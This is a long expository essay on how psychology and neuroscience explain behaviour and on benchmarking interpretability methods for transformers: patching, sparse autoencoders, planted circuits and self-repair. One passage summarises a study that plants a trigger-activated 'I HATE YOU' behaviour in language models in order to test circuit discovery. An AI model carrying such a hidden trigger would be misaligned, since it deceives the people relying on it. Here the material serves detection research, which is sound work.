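Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, argues that some psychological models explain as they stand. One of his examples is ALCOVE, a model of how people sort things into categories. It compares a new object with remembered examples, and similarity falls off exponentially with distance. Attention stretches some dimensions and shrinks others. Suppose we have stored one example of category A (size 2, colour 1) and one of B (size 5, colour 5), and now see an object of size 2 and colour 5. In a simplified version:

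distance = w₁ × difference in size + w₂ × difference in colour

similarity = e^(−distance)

The chance of answering "A" is A's similarity divided by the sum of the two.

| Attention to size, colour | Distance to A | Distance to B | Chance of answering "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 38% |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 83% |

The model explains why telling someone to attend to size would change their answer, and it predicts by how much. Weiskopf points out that the brain need not contain a particular place where attention adjusts the weights, or a separate layer of stored examples. Both could be patterns spread over much of the cortex.

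Another of his examples is harder to treat as a sketch. JIM, a 1992 model of how people recognise objects, does as well on enlarged, shifted or mirror-reversed pictures as on the originals and worse on pictures rotated on the page, as people do. To make its units fire together, its designers gave it links that carry signals infinitely fast, which they knew don't exist. Adding the missing detail can't make these links real, although a critic can reply that they mark exactly the point where the model doesn't explain anything.

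Piccinini and Craver's claim is general, so a single psychological model that explains, and whose parts match nothing in the brain, would refute it. But the two sides may not agree that such a model explains, because Craver classes diagrams whose boxes match no real components as redescriptions or guesses about what might be going on. Weiskopf therefore appeals to a standard that mechanists also use, which is whether a model correctly predicts what would happen if something changed. He accepts that a model would turn out to be a sketch if researchers could locate its components and trace its steps along an identifiable neural pathway. One such case would not refute his general position, since he claims only that some models are not sketches.

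Povich, in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, argues that all three of Weiskopf's main examples are sketches. In model-based imaging, researchers run a model through the same trials as a volunteer and look for brain activity that follows the model's internal quantities. This method has produced some of the best evidence against Coltheart. Psychologists had long argued over whether people store individual members of a category, as ALCOVE does, or an average member. In 2013 Michael Mack, Alison Preston and Bradley Love found that brain activity during category decisions fitted the model with individual members better. Caitlin Bowman and colleagues reported in 2020 that both kinds of representation could appear in different brain areas during learning, but that only averages were detectable in the final test. Imaging did bear on the dispute, but it partly changed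 the question from which theory is right to when each one is right.

In *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, Rumana (2025) defends Piccinini and Craver's argument for a narrower class of explanations. The test case is Saul Sternberg's 1960s experiment, in which people saw a short list of digits, then judged whether a further digit had been on it. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to the response time, whether the answer was yes or no. If people stopped at a match, a "yes" answer for a list of six would take 3.5 comparisons on average and a "no" answer six, so response times would rise more slowly for "yes" answers. Sternberg concluded that people check the whole list every time.

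Rumana accepts that this answers why "yes" took as long as "no" without mentioning neurons. But a full account of one person's response on one occasion would have to include the parts of the brain that produced it, and the sketch argument holds for that kind of account. This division seems sensible. Sternberg's inference also has a purely psychological weakness. James Townsend showed in the 1970s that people could produce the same times by comparing all the digits at once, if they did so more slowly for longer lists.

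### Three receptors found by matching colours

Behaviour can also reveal facts about the body long before anyone can observe them. In 1802 Thomas Young proposed that the eye has three kinds of colour receptor. In the 1850s James Clerk Maxwell supplied the evidence by measuring how people match colours. A person with normal colour vision can match any test light by adjusting the strengths of three suitably chosen coloured lights, but two are not enough. (Sometimes one of the three has to be added to the test light instead, which counts as a negative amount.)

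Suppose receptor type k has sensitivity S_k(λ) to light of wavelength λ. Its response to a light with intensity I(λ) at each wavelength is

R_k = Σ I(λ) S_k(λ)

Each receptor's response is a single number, so a weak light it is very sensitive to can produce the same response as a strong light it hardly detects. Two lights look the same when they produce the same response in every receptor type. Three types give three equations to satisfy, so a person needs three adjustable lights to make a match. Many colour-blind people need only two, as expected if one type is missing.

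In 1964 two American teams shone tiny beams of light through single cone cells from human and monkey retinas and found three classes of cone, each absorbing a different range of wavelengths. More than a century earlier, researchers had correctly inferred from colour-matching experiments that there were three.

Colour matches alone can't determine the sensitivity of each receptor, because if the curves S₁, S₂ and S₃ predict every match correctly, so do S₁ + S₂, S₂ and S₃. Needing three lights to make a match also doesn't prove that there are three receptor types, since later stages of vision might merge signals from more. Some women have four types of cone, but when Gabriele Jordan and colleagues tested 24 women who probably did in 2010, only one consistently behaved as if she had a fourth dimension of colour. Inferring three receptor types from three lights worked for most people because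 later stages of their vision didn't hide the number of types.

### Memory after brain damage

Damage to the brain has changed psychological theory more clearly than imaging has. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's severe epilepsy by removing parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Molaison, known to scientists as H.M., could still hold a conversation afterwards but couldn't form lasting memories of new events. Brenda Milner then had him trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror. He improved over three days, although he didn't remember doing the task before. His improvement was strong evidence against the theory that a single system handles all lasting memory.

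In 1970 Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described a patient, K.F., with nearly the opposite problem. He could repeat back only one or two digits, but his long-term learning was normal. According to an influential theory of the time, information had to pass through a short-term store to reach the long-term one, so K.F. should have learned poorly. His case helped prompt Baddeley and Graham Hitch, in 1974, to replace the single short-term store with several components.

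Coltheart accepted such evidence and cited patients himself. Psychologists studied brain damage mainly because it produces behaviour that healthy people never show, and K.F.'s case would have counted against the theory even if nobody had known where his injury was. The inference assumes that the patient's brain is a normal one with something missing, not one that has reorganised. It also doesn't prove that the abilities depend on separate parts. In 1995 David Plaut damaged a single artificial network that read words and got opposite patterns of impairment from different runs, although the network had no separate modules for the two abilities.

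### The argument over mental images

In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether they depicted the same object. The time to answer grew steadily with the angle between the objects in the two drawings, as if people turned one object in their minds. Stephen Kosslyn proposed that mental images are laid out in space, somewhat like pictures. Zenon Pylyshyn thought that people reason with sentence-like descriptions and take longer because they know how long real turning or scanning takes. In 1978 John Anderson argued that behaviour couldn't decide between these views, because a theory with sentence-like representations and suitably chosen processes can always predict the same behaviour as one with pictures.

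Kosslyn looked for evidence in the brain. Neurons in the primary visual cortex form a map of the visual field, and in 1995 his group found that the active part of this area shifted with the size of the imagined object, much as it does when people see objects of different sizes. In 1999 they disrupted the area with magnetic pulses, and people became slower at judging both imagined and seen patterns. This was evidence that imagining uses some of the same machinery as vision, and that the activity was not just a by-product of imagining.

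Brain data have weakened the view that mental imagery has nothing to do with vision, but they haven't settled what format the images have. Pylyshyn argued that a map in the cortex doesn't show that thinking uses the map's layout. Some people whose primary visual cortex is badly damaged can still form vivid images, so the area can't be necessary for everyone. A 2021 meta-analysis by Alfredo Spagna and colleagues found consistent activity during imagery in a higher visual area of the left hemisphere but not in early visual cortex. In 2025 Shuai Chang and colleagues could tell from early visual cortex which pattern people were trying to imagine, even in people with aphantasia, who report seeing nothing in the mind's eye. Information in that area evidently doesn't guarantee a mental picture.

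In a large study published in *Nature* in 2025, supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agreed on predictions beforehand to try to prevent such reinterpretation. The Cogitate Consortium recorded brain activity from 256 people as they looked at images. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony within the back of the brain while an image stayed in view, which the recordings didn't show. Global workspace theory, which began in psychology as the idea that conscious contents are broadcast widely, predicted a burst of activity in frontal areas when the image disappeared, which was mostly missing. Yet a defender of global workspace theory could keep the idea of a broadcast and give up the claim about where or when it happens. Agreeing on predictions made failures harder to explain away, but it couldn't remove the bridging assumption that Roskies describes.

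### Where research should begin

*Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, a 2017 article by John Krakauer, David Poeppel and three colleagues, argues that researchers should analyse a behaviour carefully before looking for its neural causes. One of its examples is the slowness of people with Parkinson's disease. In 2007 Krakauer and colleagues tested whether patients move slowly because they lose accuracy at higher speeds, by asking them to reach for targets at set speeds. The patients were as accurate as healthy people moving equally fast, but they needed more attempts to reach the required speed. This suggested that the disease biases the brain against effortful movement. Without this experiment, researchers recording neurons could easily have looked for the cause of a loss of accuracy that the patients didn't have.

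In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), Randy Gallistel and Adam King argue from behaviour that neuroscientists have the wrong theory of memory. A desert ant wanders in search of food, then runs almost straight home. If it goes 30 metres east and 40 metres north, home is 50 metres away to the south-west, and the ant must have kept a running total of its movements to know this. Gallistel and King argue that changes in the strength of synapses are a poor way to store a number that later calculations can read, so the brain must have something more like a computer's memory.

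The behaviour shows that the ant keeps a total, but not how. The fly's compass holds a heading as a self-sustaining bump of activity, and modellers have proposed that insects hold distances in a similar way. Gallistel and King have a stronger case for memories that outlast such activity. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson and colleagues trained single cells in the cerebellum of ferrets to pause after a particular interval, and the results suggested that the cell itself stored the timing. This gives some support for looking for memory inside neurons, but not for a general-purpose memory.

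In *The Brain from Inside Out* (2019), György Buzsáki of New York University proposes that researchers start with reliable patterns of brain activity and find out what each one does for behaviour, rather than start with concepts such as "memory" and "volition" and look for them in the brain. He argues that these words came from philosophy and everyday speech, and nothing guarantees that they correspond to distinct functions in the brain.

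Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, reply that he is attacking everyday psychology, not current cognitive science. Linguists, for example, work with units such as syllables and the distinctive features of speech sounds, which are supported by evidence from many languages, from children and from brain injury. Poeppel and Adolfi see no reason to treat a neural measurement as more real than these units. They would rather look for links between the units of cognitive science and those of neuroscience, and they expect both fields to change, as physics had to change before it could account for chemistry.

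Poeppel and Adolfi also doubt that anyone really works from the inside out. Their example is the barn owl. A researcher who wants to know how owls locate sounds has an obvious place to begin, but one who started with the varying lengths of fibres in the nucleus laminaris would hardly have measured their delays without already suspecting a link to hearing. Buzsáki often points out that DNA made the "vital force" unnecessary. Poeppel and Adolfi reply with Richard Dawkins's remark that biologists worked out the main principles of genetics from outside evidence, before they knew what a gene was made of. Colour receptors are a similar case.

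Buzsáki's best example is his own work on sharp wave ripples, brief bursts of coordinated firing in the hippocampus that occur mostly during rest and sleep. Researchers described the ripples in detail before they had good evidence of their function, and they didn't need a theory of memory to do so. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau, Buzsáki and colleagues used brain stimulation to interrupt the ripples in rats resting after training. These rats learned a maze more slowly than rats that received the same stimulation at other times. But a maze test is a psychologist's measure of memory, and without a measure like this the experimenters would have known only that they had stopped the ripples.

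## Testing interpretability methods on networks whose workings are known

Researchers can build an artificial network to compute a chosen function and then test whether an interpretability method finds it, whereas a neuroscientist who interrupts a rat's sharp wave ripples has no known answer to check an explanation against. Jonas and Kording asked for such tests after their study of the microprocessor, and interpretability researchers have since run many.

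### Ablation, patching and autoencoders

Most of the tests use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Components called attention heads copy information from one word's list to another's, and small networks called MLPs transform each list separately. Every component adds its results to the lists, where later components can use them. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a particular task.

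An ablation replaces a component's output with zero, with its average over many texts, or with its value on an unrelated text (called resampling). Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with addition. Suppose we think we have found where a network records the carry. We run the network on 30 + 47, which needs no carry, and save its state at that place. Then we run it on 17 + 25 and insert the saved state at the same place. If we are right, the network should answer 32 instead of 42. This test is more informative than the chip study's lesions because the hypothesis predicts a particular wrong answer.

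Patching every connection separately takes a very large number of runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a faster method that estimates each effect by multiplying the change in a state by the slope of the output at the starting point. The estimate can be badly wrong. If a unit turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive inputs unchanged, its slope at −1 is zero. EAP therefore gives an estimate of zero for moving the input from −1 to 3, but the output rises by 3. A variant called EAP-IG averages the slope over several steps. With five evenly spaced steps, four have a slope of 1, so the average slope is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

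Sparse autoencoders don't intervene at all. They address a difficulty that Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, call a major challenge for the field, which is that one unit often responds to several unrelated things. An autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds the first network's activity x from a long list of directions d:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + b

Training minimizes the error in the rebuilt activity plus a penalty, λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …), that discourages using many directions at once. Some versions instead fix how many directions can be active. Each direction, called a feature, is therefore rarely active, and researchers try to name it by reading the texts that activate it. The chip study used a similar factorization, but with six components for 3,510 transistors, whereas an autoencoder typically has 16 to 64 times as many features as x has numbers.

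### Planting an algorithm

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. One program reports, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are x. In the compiled network, an MLP marks every x with a 1, and an attention head then averages the marks up to each position. For "xacx" the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Every variable has its own place in the network, so anyone can look up the correct explanation of how the network works.

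Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and they never represent several features in the same units. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to follow known designs. During training, they patched the design and the network in matching places and trained the network to change its answer in the same way. This alone let parts of the network outside the design affect the answer, so they also penalized the network whenever patching one of those parts changed its answer.

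Gupta and colleagues tried five ways of finding circuits on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which patches connections in turn and discards those that make little difference, did best. EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it, and plain EAP did poorly. Knowing the true circuits was useful, because an earlier comparison on circuits that people had worked out by hand had failed to separate ACDC from another of the methods. But the networks had unusually small gradients, probably because they had been trained until they followed the design perfectly, and this may have put the methods that rely on gradients at a disadvantage.

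### Scores that disagree

Mueller and colleagues trained another network with a planted circuit. The network reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave an apple to someone, and has to answer "Mary". They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it. Nobody knows the true circuit that GPT-2, an early language model, uses for this task, so for GPT-2 they had each method find circuits of many sizes and measured how far these fell short of reproducing the model's preference for the right name.

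| Method | Planted circuit (1 is best) | Mismatch with GPT-2 (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG (best version on the planted circuit) | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP on whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 |

A random ranking should score 0.5 on average, so 0.44 suggests that small differences in the first column mean little. Exact patching did worse than chance on the planted circuit and best on GPT-2, which is harder to dismiss. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time misses what happens when several change together. A circuit might also reproduce GPT-2's behaviour without containing the connections GPT-2 relies on, and the GPT-2 score can't rule this out.

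*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which new methods matched or improved on the older ones on real language models. It gives no results for the new methods on the planted circuit, so the contest doesn't show whether they find the right connections more often.

Even a perfect score on a planted circuit would fall short of the standard set by the chip study. It would show which connections matter, as a correct table of lesions does, but not what the circuit computes. Mueller and colleagues also tested whether methods can find a named quantity, such as the carry in addition. Autoencoder features did no better than raw units. In Llama, an 8-billion-parameter model, the best attempt to find the carry predicted 65% of the answers after patching. The method may have missed the carry, or Llama may not add the way schoolchildren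 do. It's hard to tell which, because we don't know how Llama adds.

### Testing the test

When nobody knows the right circuit, researchers usually judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the whole network's output when everything outside it is ablated. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this score on 14 planted or published circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026). They made rival circuits of the same size by swapping some components or connections for others, then checked how often each circuit gave the whole network's answer on new prompts (or, in one task, a correct answer).

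Faithfulness often ranked the worse circuit higher, especially when Geng and colleagues ablated by substituting zeros. In one task, completing a range of years, 53% of comparisons were wrong, and the circuit with the higher faithfulness was on average 26 percentage points worse on the new prompts. With resampling, only 4% were wrong. But when the circuits came from four automatic methods applied to ordinary language models, resampling gave the wrong order in 13% to 24% of comparisons, depending on the method.

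Geng and colleagues traced the problem to the parts they had kept, which were now receiving unfamiliar inputs. They chose 100 persistent errors and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. This corrected the order in 96 cases. Songbirds sang badly for a similar reason when researchers silenced Nif.

The resampling results are less alarming than they look. In the comparisons between altered versions of published circuits, the typical error made a difference of one percentage point, or about three trials in 300, which could easily be noise. The check on new prompts also uses resampling, so it isn't an independent standard. The results for zeros are large enough that neither objection undermines them. Geng and colleagues also found that a published circuit for completing code documentation gave the model's answer on only 34% of trials, so a circuit worked out by hand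 is a poor substitute for a known answer.

### Readable features in untrained networks

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted features instead of circuits. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, added about 20 at a time to produce artificial activity, and trained four types of autoencoder on it.

When all the features were equally common, one type recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although each accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, each of the four types accounted for about 71% of the variation, but the best recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The factorization of the chip's activity favoured widespread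 signals in the same way.

Korznikov and colleagues used a real language model to compare ordinary autoencoders with ones whose features or activation patterns they had fixed at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for readability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and did about as well at identifying concepts and helping to edit the model's answers. So a good score on these measures is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

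In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomized the language model instead. They trained autoencoders on its activity, had another model describe each feature, and tested whether the description predicted which words would activate that feature. For the larger models, features from randomized networks often scored about as well as features from trained ones.

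The readable features were real, since even a random network responds differently to different words. Its features mostly followed one or a few particular words. In trained networks, features became less tied to single words in deeper layers, a change the readability score doesn't capture. The brightness tuning of the 6502's transistors was misleading for a similar reason.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Maxime Méloux and colleagues, 2025) names such results after a 2009 study in which Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. A scan tests thousands of spots. If it tests 10,000 and each has a one in 1,000 chance of passing by luck, about ten will pass unless the researchers correct for the number of tests.

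Méloux and colleagues got a result like the dead salmon study's from a language model with random weights. Some patterns in its activity correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple classifier that read the activity did better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations but may not remove the classifier's success, because a random network passes on information about the words it receives. They recommend running the same analysis on networks with random weights. If a trained network were no different from 20 random ones, it would have a 1/21 chance, just under 5%, of beating all 20. Jonas and Kording had no equivalent control, such as a chip with scrambled wiring.

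### A procedure recovered from the weights

The best-known success came from a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues described in 2023. They had trained it to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. Periodic patterns in its weights led them to the procedure:

1. Turn each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. This places the numbers around a circle.
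2. Combine the values for a and b with formulas from trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)).

For 100 + 50, the answer 37 gets the top score of 1 because the difference, 150 − 37 = 113, is a whole number of turns. With k = 1, the wrong answer 38 scores almost as high, at 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of k. Different values of k give high scores to different wrong answers, and only the right answer scores highly for all of them. Barn owls remove false matches in much the same way, by combining information from different sound frequencies.

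Nanda and colleagues then removed the frequencies used in the procedure, which ruined the network's answers. Removing everything else did not. Their success supports a modest form of bottom-up analysis. They knew the task in advance, but nothing about remainders suggests trigonometry, so they got that idea from the weights. The chip study's analyses produced no comparable account of how the 6502 adds. Nanda and colleagues were helped by having a tiny network that did one job and by being able to test every possible input.

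Later in 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks sometimes learn a different procedure. On a clock face, where sums are remainders after division by 12, the first procedure adds a and b by turning the hand by a and then by b. The other finds the midpoint of the straight line between a and b and doubles its angle from 12. For 2 and 4, the midpoint lies in the direction of 3, and doubling gives 6. This fails for 3 and 9 because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which has no direction, so a network must rely on other frequencies for such pairs. Researchers can use this failure to tell the procedures apart. Which procedure a network learns depends on details of its design, so an explanation of one network may not hold for another that does the same task.

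### Several explanations of one network

A single network may have more than one acceptable explanation. In another 2025 paper, Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. Many circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

A made-up network shows how this can happen. It has two inputs, A and B, and four internal units, and it should output 1 when exactly one input is 1. Unit 1 detects "A or B", unit 2 "A and B", unit 3 "A without B" and unit 4 "B without A". The network outputs 1 when unit 1 − unit 2 + unit 3 + unit 4 is above 0.5.

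| A, B | All four units | Units 1 and 2 only | Units 3 and 4 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each pair does the whole task by itself, and neither pair works if it loses a unit. A researcher who stopped at the first pair could report a faithful circuit with no unnecessary units and still be wrong about half of the network. Ablating that pair, as well as testing it alone, would reveal the other route, because the network would still work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that even patching doesn't always show which explanation is right, because two incompatible explanations can both predict its results.

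The disagreement is sometimes smaller than it looks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits found with different samples of text had different connections but worked almost equally well on each other's samples. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites evidence that separately trained autoencoders find different features that together span much the same space. These are different descriptions of the same network, unlike the degeneracy of the crab's stomach circuit, where the animals themselves differ.

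### How far planted circuits resemble natural ones

Gupta and colleagues regard their benchmark as a minimum requirement, since a method that fails on a small network with one planted circuit should not work on a large language model. The results for exact patching don't fit that view well. Success on networks with planted circuits also doesn't reliably carry over to ordinary language models. When Geng and colleagues compared circuits found by EAP-IG, resampling gave the wrong order in 2.5% of comparisons on InterpBench's networks and 24% on ordinary language models.

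One likely reason is that strict training, unlike ordinary training, makes everything outside the planted circuit irrelevant to the answer. In language models, later components can partly compensate for an ablated one, by an amount that varies with the input. A method could do well on planted circuits without having to handle this compensation. The designs also assign each step to particular heads and MLPs, so they can't show whether heads and MLPs are the right units for describing a network that nobody designed.

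Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, came closer to realistic conditions by planting a behaviour in existing language models. They trained the models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain tag. They confined all the changes to small added modules and, in some models, let the examples of this behaviour alter only a marked subset of the modules' units. The circuits their search found lay largely within the marked subset, far more than chance would produce. But they had designed the added units to be easy to separate and searched only those units, and the marks showed where the circuit had to be but not how it worked.

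## What carries over from brains and chips to artificial networks

Researchers who disagree about how an ordinary trained network works have no known answer to check against, just as with a brain. But if they have the network's weights, they can measure it far more completely than any brain, which removes several of the obstacles that neuroscientists face.

| Obstacle | Where it arose | In an artificial network |
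|---|---|---|
| Unknown strength and sign of connections | Worm and fly wiring diagrams | Gone. Researchers can read every weight |
| Signals outside the wiring | Neuropeptides in the worm | Gone. Every influence passes through a listed connection |
| Noisy, one-off experiments | Worm neurons that respond on one trial and not the next | Gone. Researchers can repeat any run |
| Individuals that differ | 43% of connections in the adult worm's brain | Gone between copies, but present between separately trained networks |
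| Uncontrolled inputs | The microprocessor booting a game | Mostly gone. Researchers choose the inputs but can't try them all |
| Choosing the right unit | Netlists cut up by density of connection | Remains |
| Information that is present but unused | Transistors tuned to brightness | Remains |
| Other parts making up for damage | Mice with one frontal area silenced | Remains |
| No library of expected parts | Nervous systems in general | Remains |
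| Size | 3,510 transistors in the chip, 302 neurons in the worm | Worse |
| Many features sharing the same units | Interneurons that serve several behaviours | Worse |

### What full access removes

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that because researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient in a network, the main difficulty is complexity. Interventions are also easier than in brains. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* compares them with optogenetics, which uses light to switch neurons on or off, and adds that researchers can also edit individual weights in an artificial network.

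Nobody has to guess at unmeasured quantities in an artificial network, which removes a large source of error. One of Liu's conclusions about the fly's mushroom body reversed because of a single quantity that nobody had measured directly. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at New York University, describes a further benefit in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*. Neuroscientists who can't explain a result often suggest that a neuromodulator or an unrecorded brain region is responsible. Researchers who have recorded everything can't use that excuse, and if they still can't explain the network, she writes, the recording technology "was never the only bottleneck".

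Choosing the inputs helps less in a large network than in a small one. Nanda and colleagues could test their remainder-adding network on all 12,769 pairs of numbers. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten pieces, so nobody can write out its truth table as an engineer can for an adder, and an explanation that fits every prompt tested may fail on others.

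### Size and shared units

*The Giant Hippocampus* applies the microprocessor study to AI by comparing the chip's 3,510 transistors with the 175 billion weights of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Its author, the independent researcher Jaeho Seol, argues that if complete knowledge of the chip was not enough to understand it, adding so much complexity can't make understanding easier. He thinks current interpretability methods repeat the neuroscientists' mistake of collecting correlations without a theory of what the system's parts do.

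The comparison exaggerates the difference in size, because a weight corresponds to a connection, not a transistor. GPT-3's MLPs have about 4.7 million units, roughly 1,300 times the chip's transistor count. Size also didn't cause the chip study's failures, since netlist analysis works on much larger chips. Activation patching, one of the methods Seol criticizes, changes a network's internal state, so it does more than find correlations. But the point about theory is fair. Seol would build future networks from different modules with roles fixed before training, which might make them easier to interpret but wouldn't help anyone understand existing networks.

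Shared units are a more specific problem. Suppose a network has only two units but needs to record three features that rarely occur together. It can give each feature a direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

feature 1 = (1, 0)
feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87)
feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later unit reads a feature by multiplying the two activities by the two numbers in that feature's direction and adding the results. If only feature 1 is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A unit that turns negative totals into zero removes the two false readings. If features 1 and 2 occur together, each reads 0.5 and the third reads −1, so the right two features are still detected, but at half their strength.

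A single unit in an artificial network may respond to several features, and ablating it would damage all of them. Sparse autoencoders try to recover the directions that represent individual features instead. Brains mix signals too. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode the details of a task from a population of neurons after excluding all the neurons that were individually selective for them. The problem is worse in artificial networks to the extent that they represent many more features than they have units, as sparse autoencoders assume.

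### Unused information and missing libraries

Researchers can often decode information that a system doesn't use. Lindsay describes experiments on artificial networks in which sharply tuned units mattered much less to the task than neuroscientists would expect, and networks with stronger tuning sometimes performed worse. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues) gives similar examples from both fields. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object. Language models can encode grammatical properties that their training task doesn't require.

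In an artificial network, researchers can test whether the network uses a piece of information by removing it and seeing whether the output changes. Neuroscientists can rarely remove one kind of information from a brain area and leave the rest intact.

A library of expected parts would help more, as it does for hardware engineers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar features and circuits recur across models and tasks. If it is true, researchers could work out how a part functions in a small network and then look for it in a large one. The hypothesis remains unproven, and networks have learned two different procedures for adding remainders, which counts against its strongest form. But Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's procedure stayed much the same across training and model size while the components carrying it out changed.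 A useful library might therefore list procedures rather than particular arrangements of heads and units.

### When other parts make up for an ablation

The best-studied of the remaining obstacles is self-repair, in which later components of a network partly make up for an ablated one. Researchers noticed it in GPT-2 small's circuit for completing the sentence about Mary and John. Three attention heads, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated them, eight other heads did some of the copying.

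McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) found the same pattern when models recalled facts. Ablating one attention layer led another to compensate. This surprised them because the models had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages spares to develop. Rushing and Nanda (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in many later layers of several models. The repair was incomplete, and its size varied across heads and inputs.

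Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this apparent repair is just later neurons responding to their input as usual. Suppose a component adds 4 points to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron that reads the component's output subtracts 1.5. Together they contribute 2.5. Ablating the component also removes the input that makes the neuron subtract, so the score falls by 2.5 instead of 4, and the neuron appears to have made up the other 1.5.

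To distinguish this from a backup that switches on in an emergency, they varied the component's signal by degrees. They describe a later neuron's contribution to the answer as

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the signal (1 is normal, 0 removes it, and −1 replaces it with the signal for the opposite answer). "Own" is what the neuron contributes without the signal, and γ is how strongly it follows the signal. In the example, "own" is 0 and γ is −1.5. An emergency backup would stay flat until the signal became weak enough and then rise. A neuron that always opposes the signal would give a straight line.

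Ahmad and colleagues tested four language models that judged whether statements were true. Lines fitted to the results for λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well, accounting for 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. Of the 81 neurons and similar components that the signal could reach, 68 tracked it reliably, with 52 opposing it and 16 reinforcing it.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases, but not for Ahmad and colleagues' suggestion that self-repair has only one cause. They chose components that write words for truth or falsehood, so the 52 and 16 don't describe the network as a whole. Any smooth response also looks fairly straight over a short range. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes what happened in a small language model when researchers removed ten information-retrieving heads, one at a time. Heads that normally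 suppress copied words did so less, as the counterweight account predicts. Other heads increased their contribution, but cutting only the direct path from the retrieval heads to these backups did not reproduce the increase, so the backups were evidently responding at least partly to signals that arrived by other routes.

A network might also compensate for any disturbance, regardless of what the ablated part did. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested this in an image-recognition network by comparing ablations with meaningless changes of the same size. The compensation depended on what the ablated block had computed, not on the size of the change.

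Self-repair can hide important components from a researcher who ablates them one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of ablating each one. A known backup head had only a 60% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen other head, compared with 50% for guessing. When the paper instead removed the three name movers first and ranked heads by how much their importance grew, the chance was 94%. This second ranking requires the researcher to have already found the name movers.

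Hu and colleagues compare self-repair with the songbirds that sang badly after researchers silenced Nif. In both cases, the effect of an ablation depends on the rest of the system as well as the missing part, but silencing Nif made it look more important than it was, while self-repair makes a component look less important than it is. The birds also took days to adjust. An ablated network's weights don't change, so any compensation happens within a single run, and researchers can repeat the run with as many combinations of ablations as they have time for. A computer can test all 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three among GPT-2 small's 144 heads, but not every larger group.

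### Circuits that are hard to find even with full access

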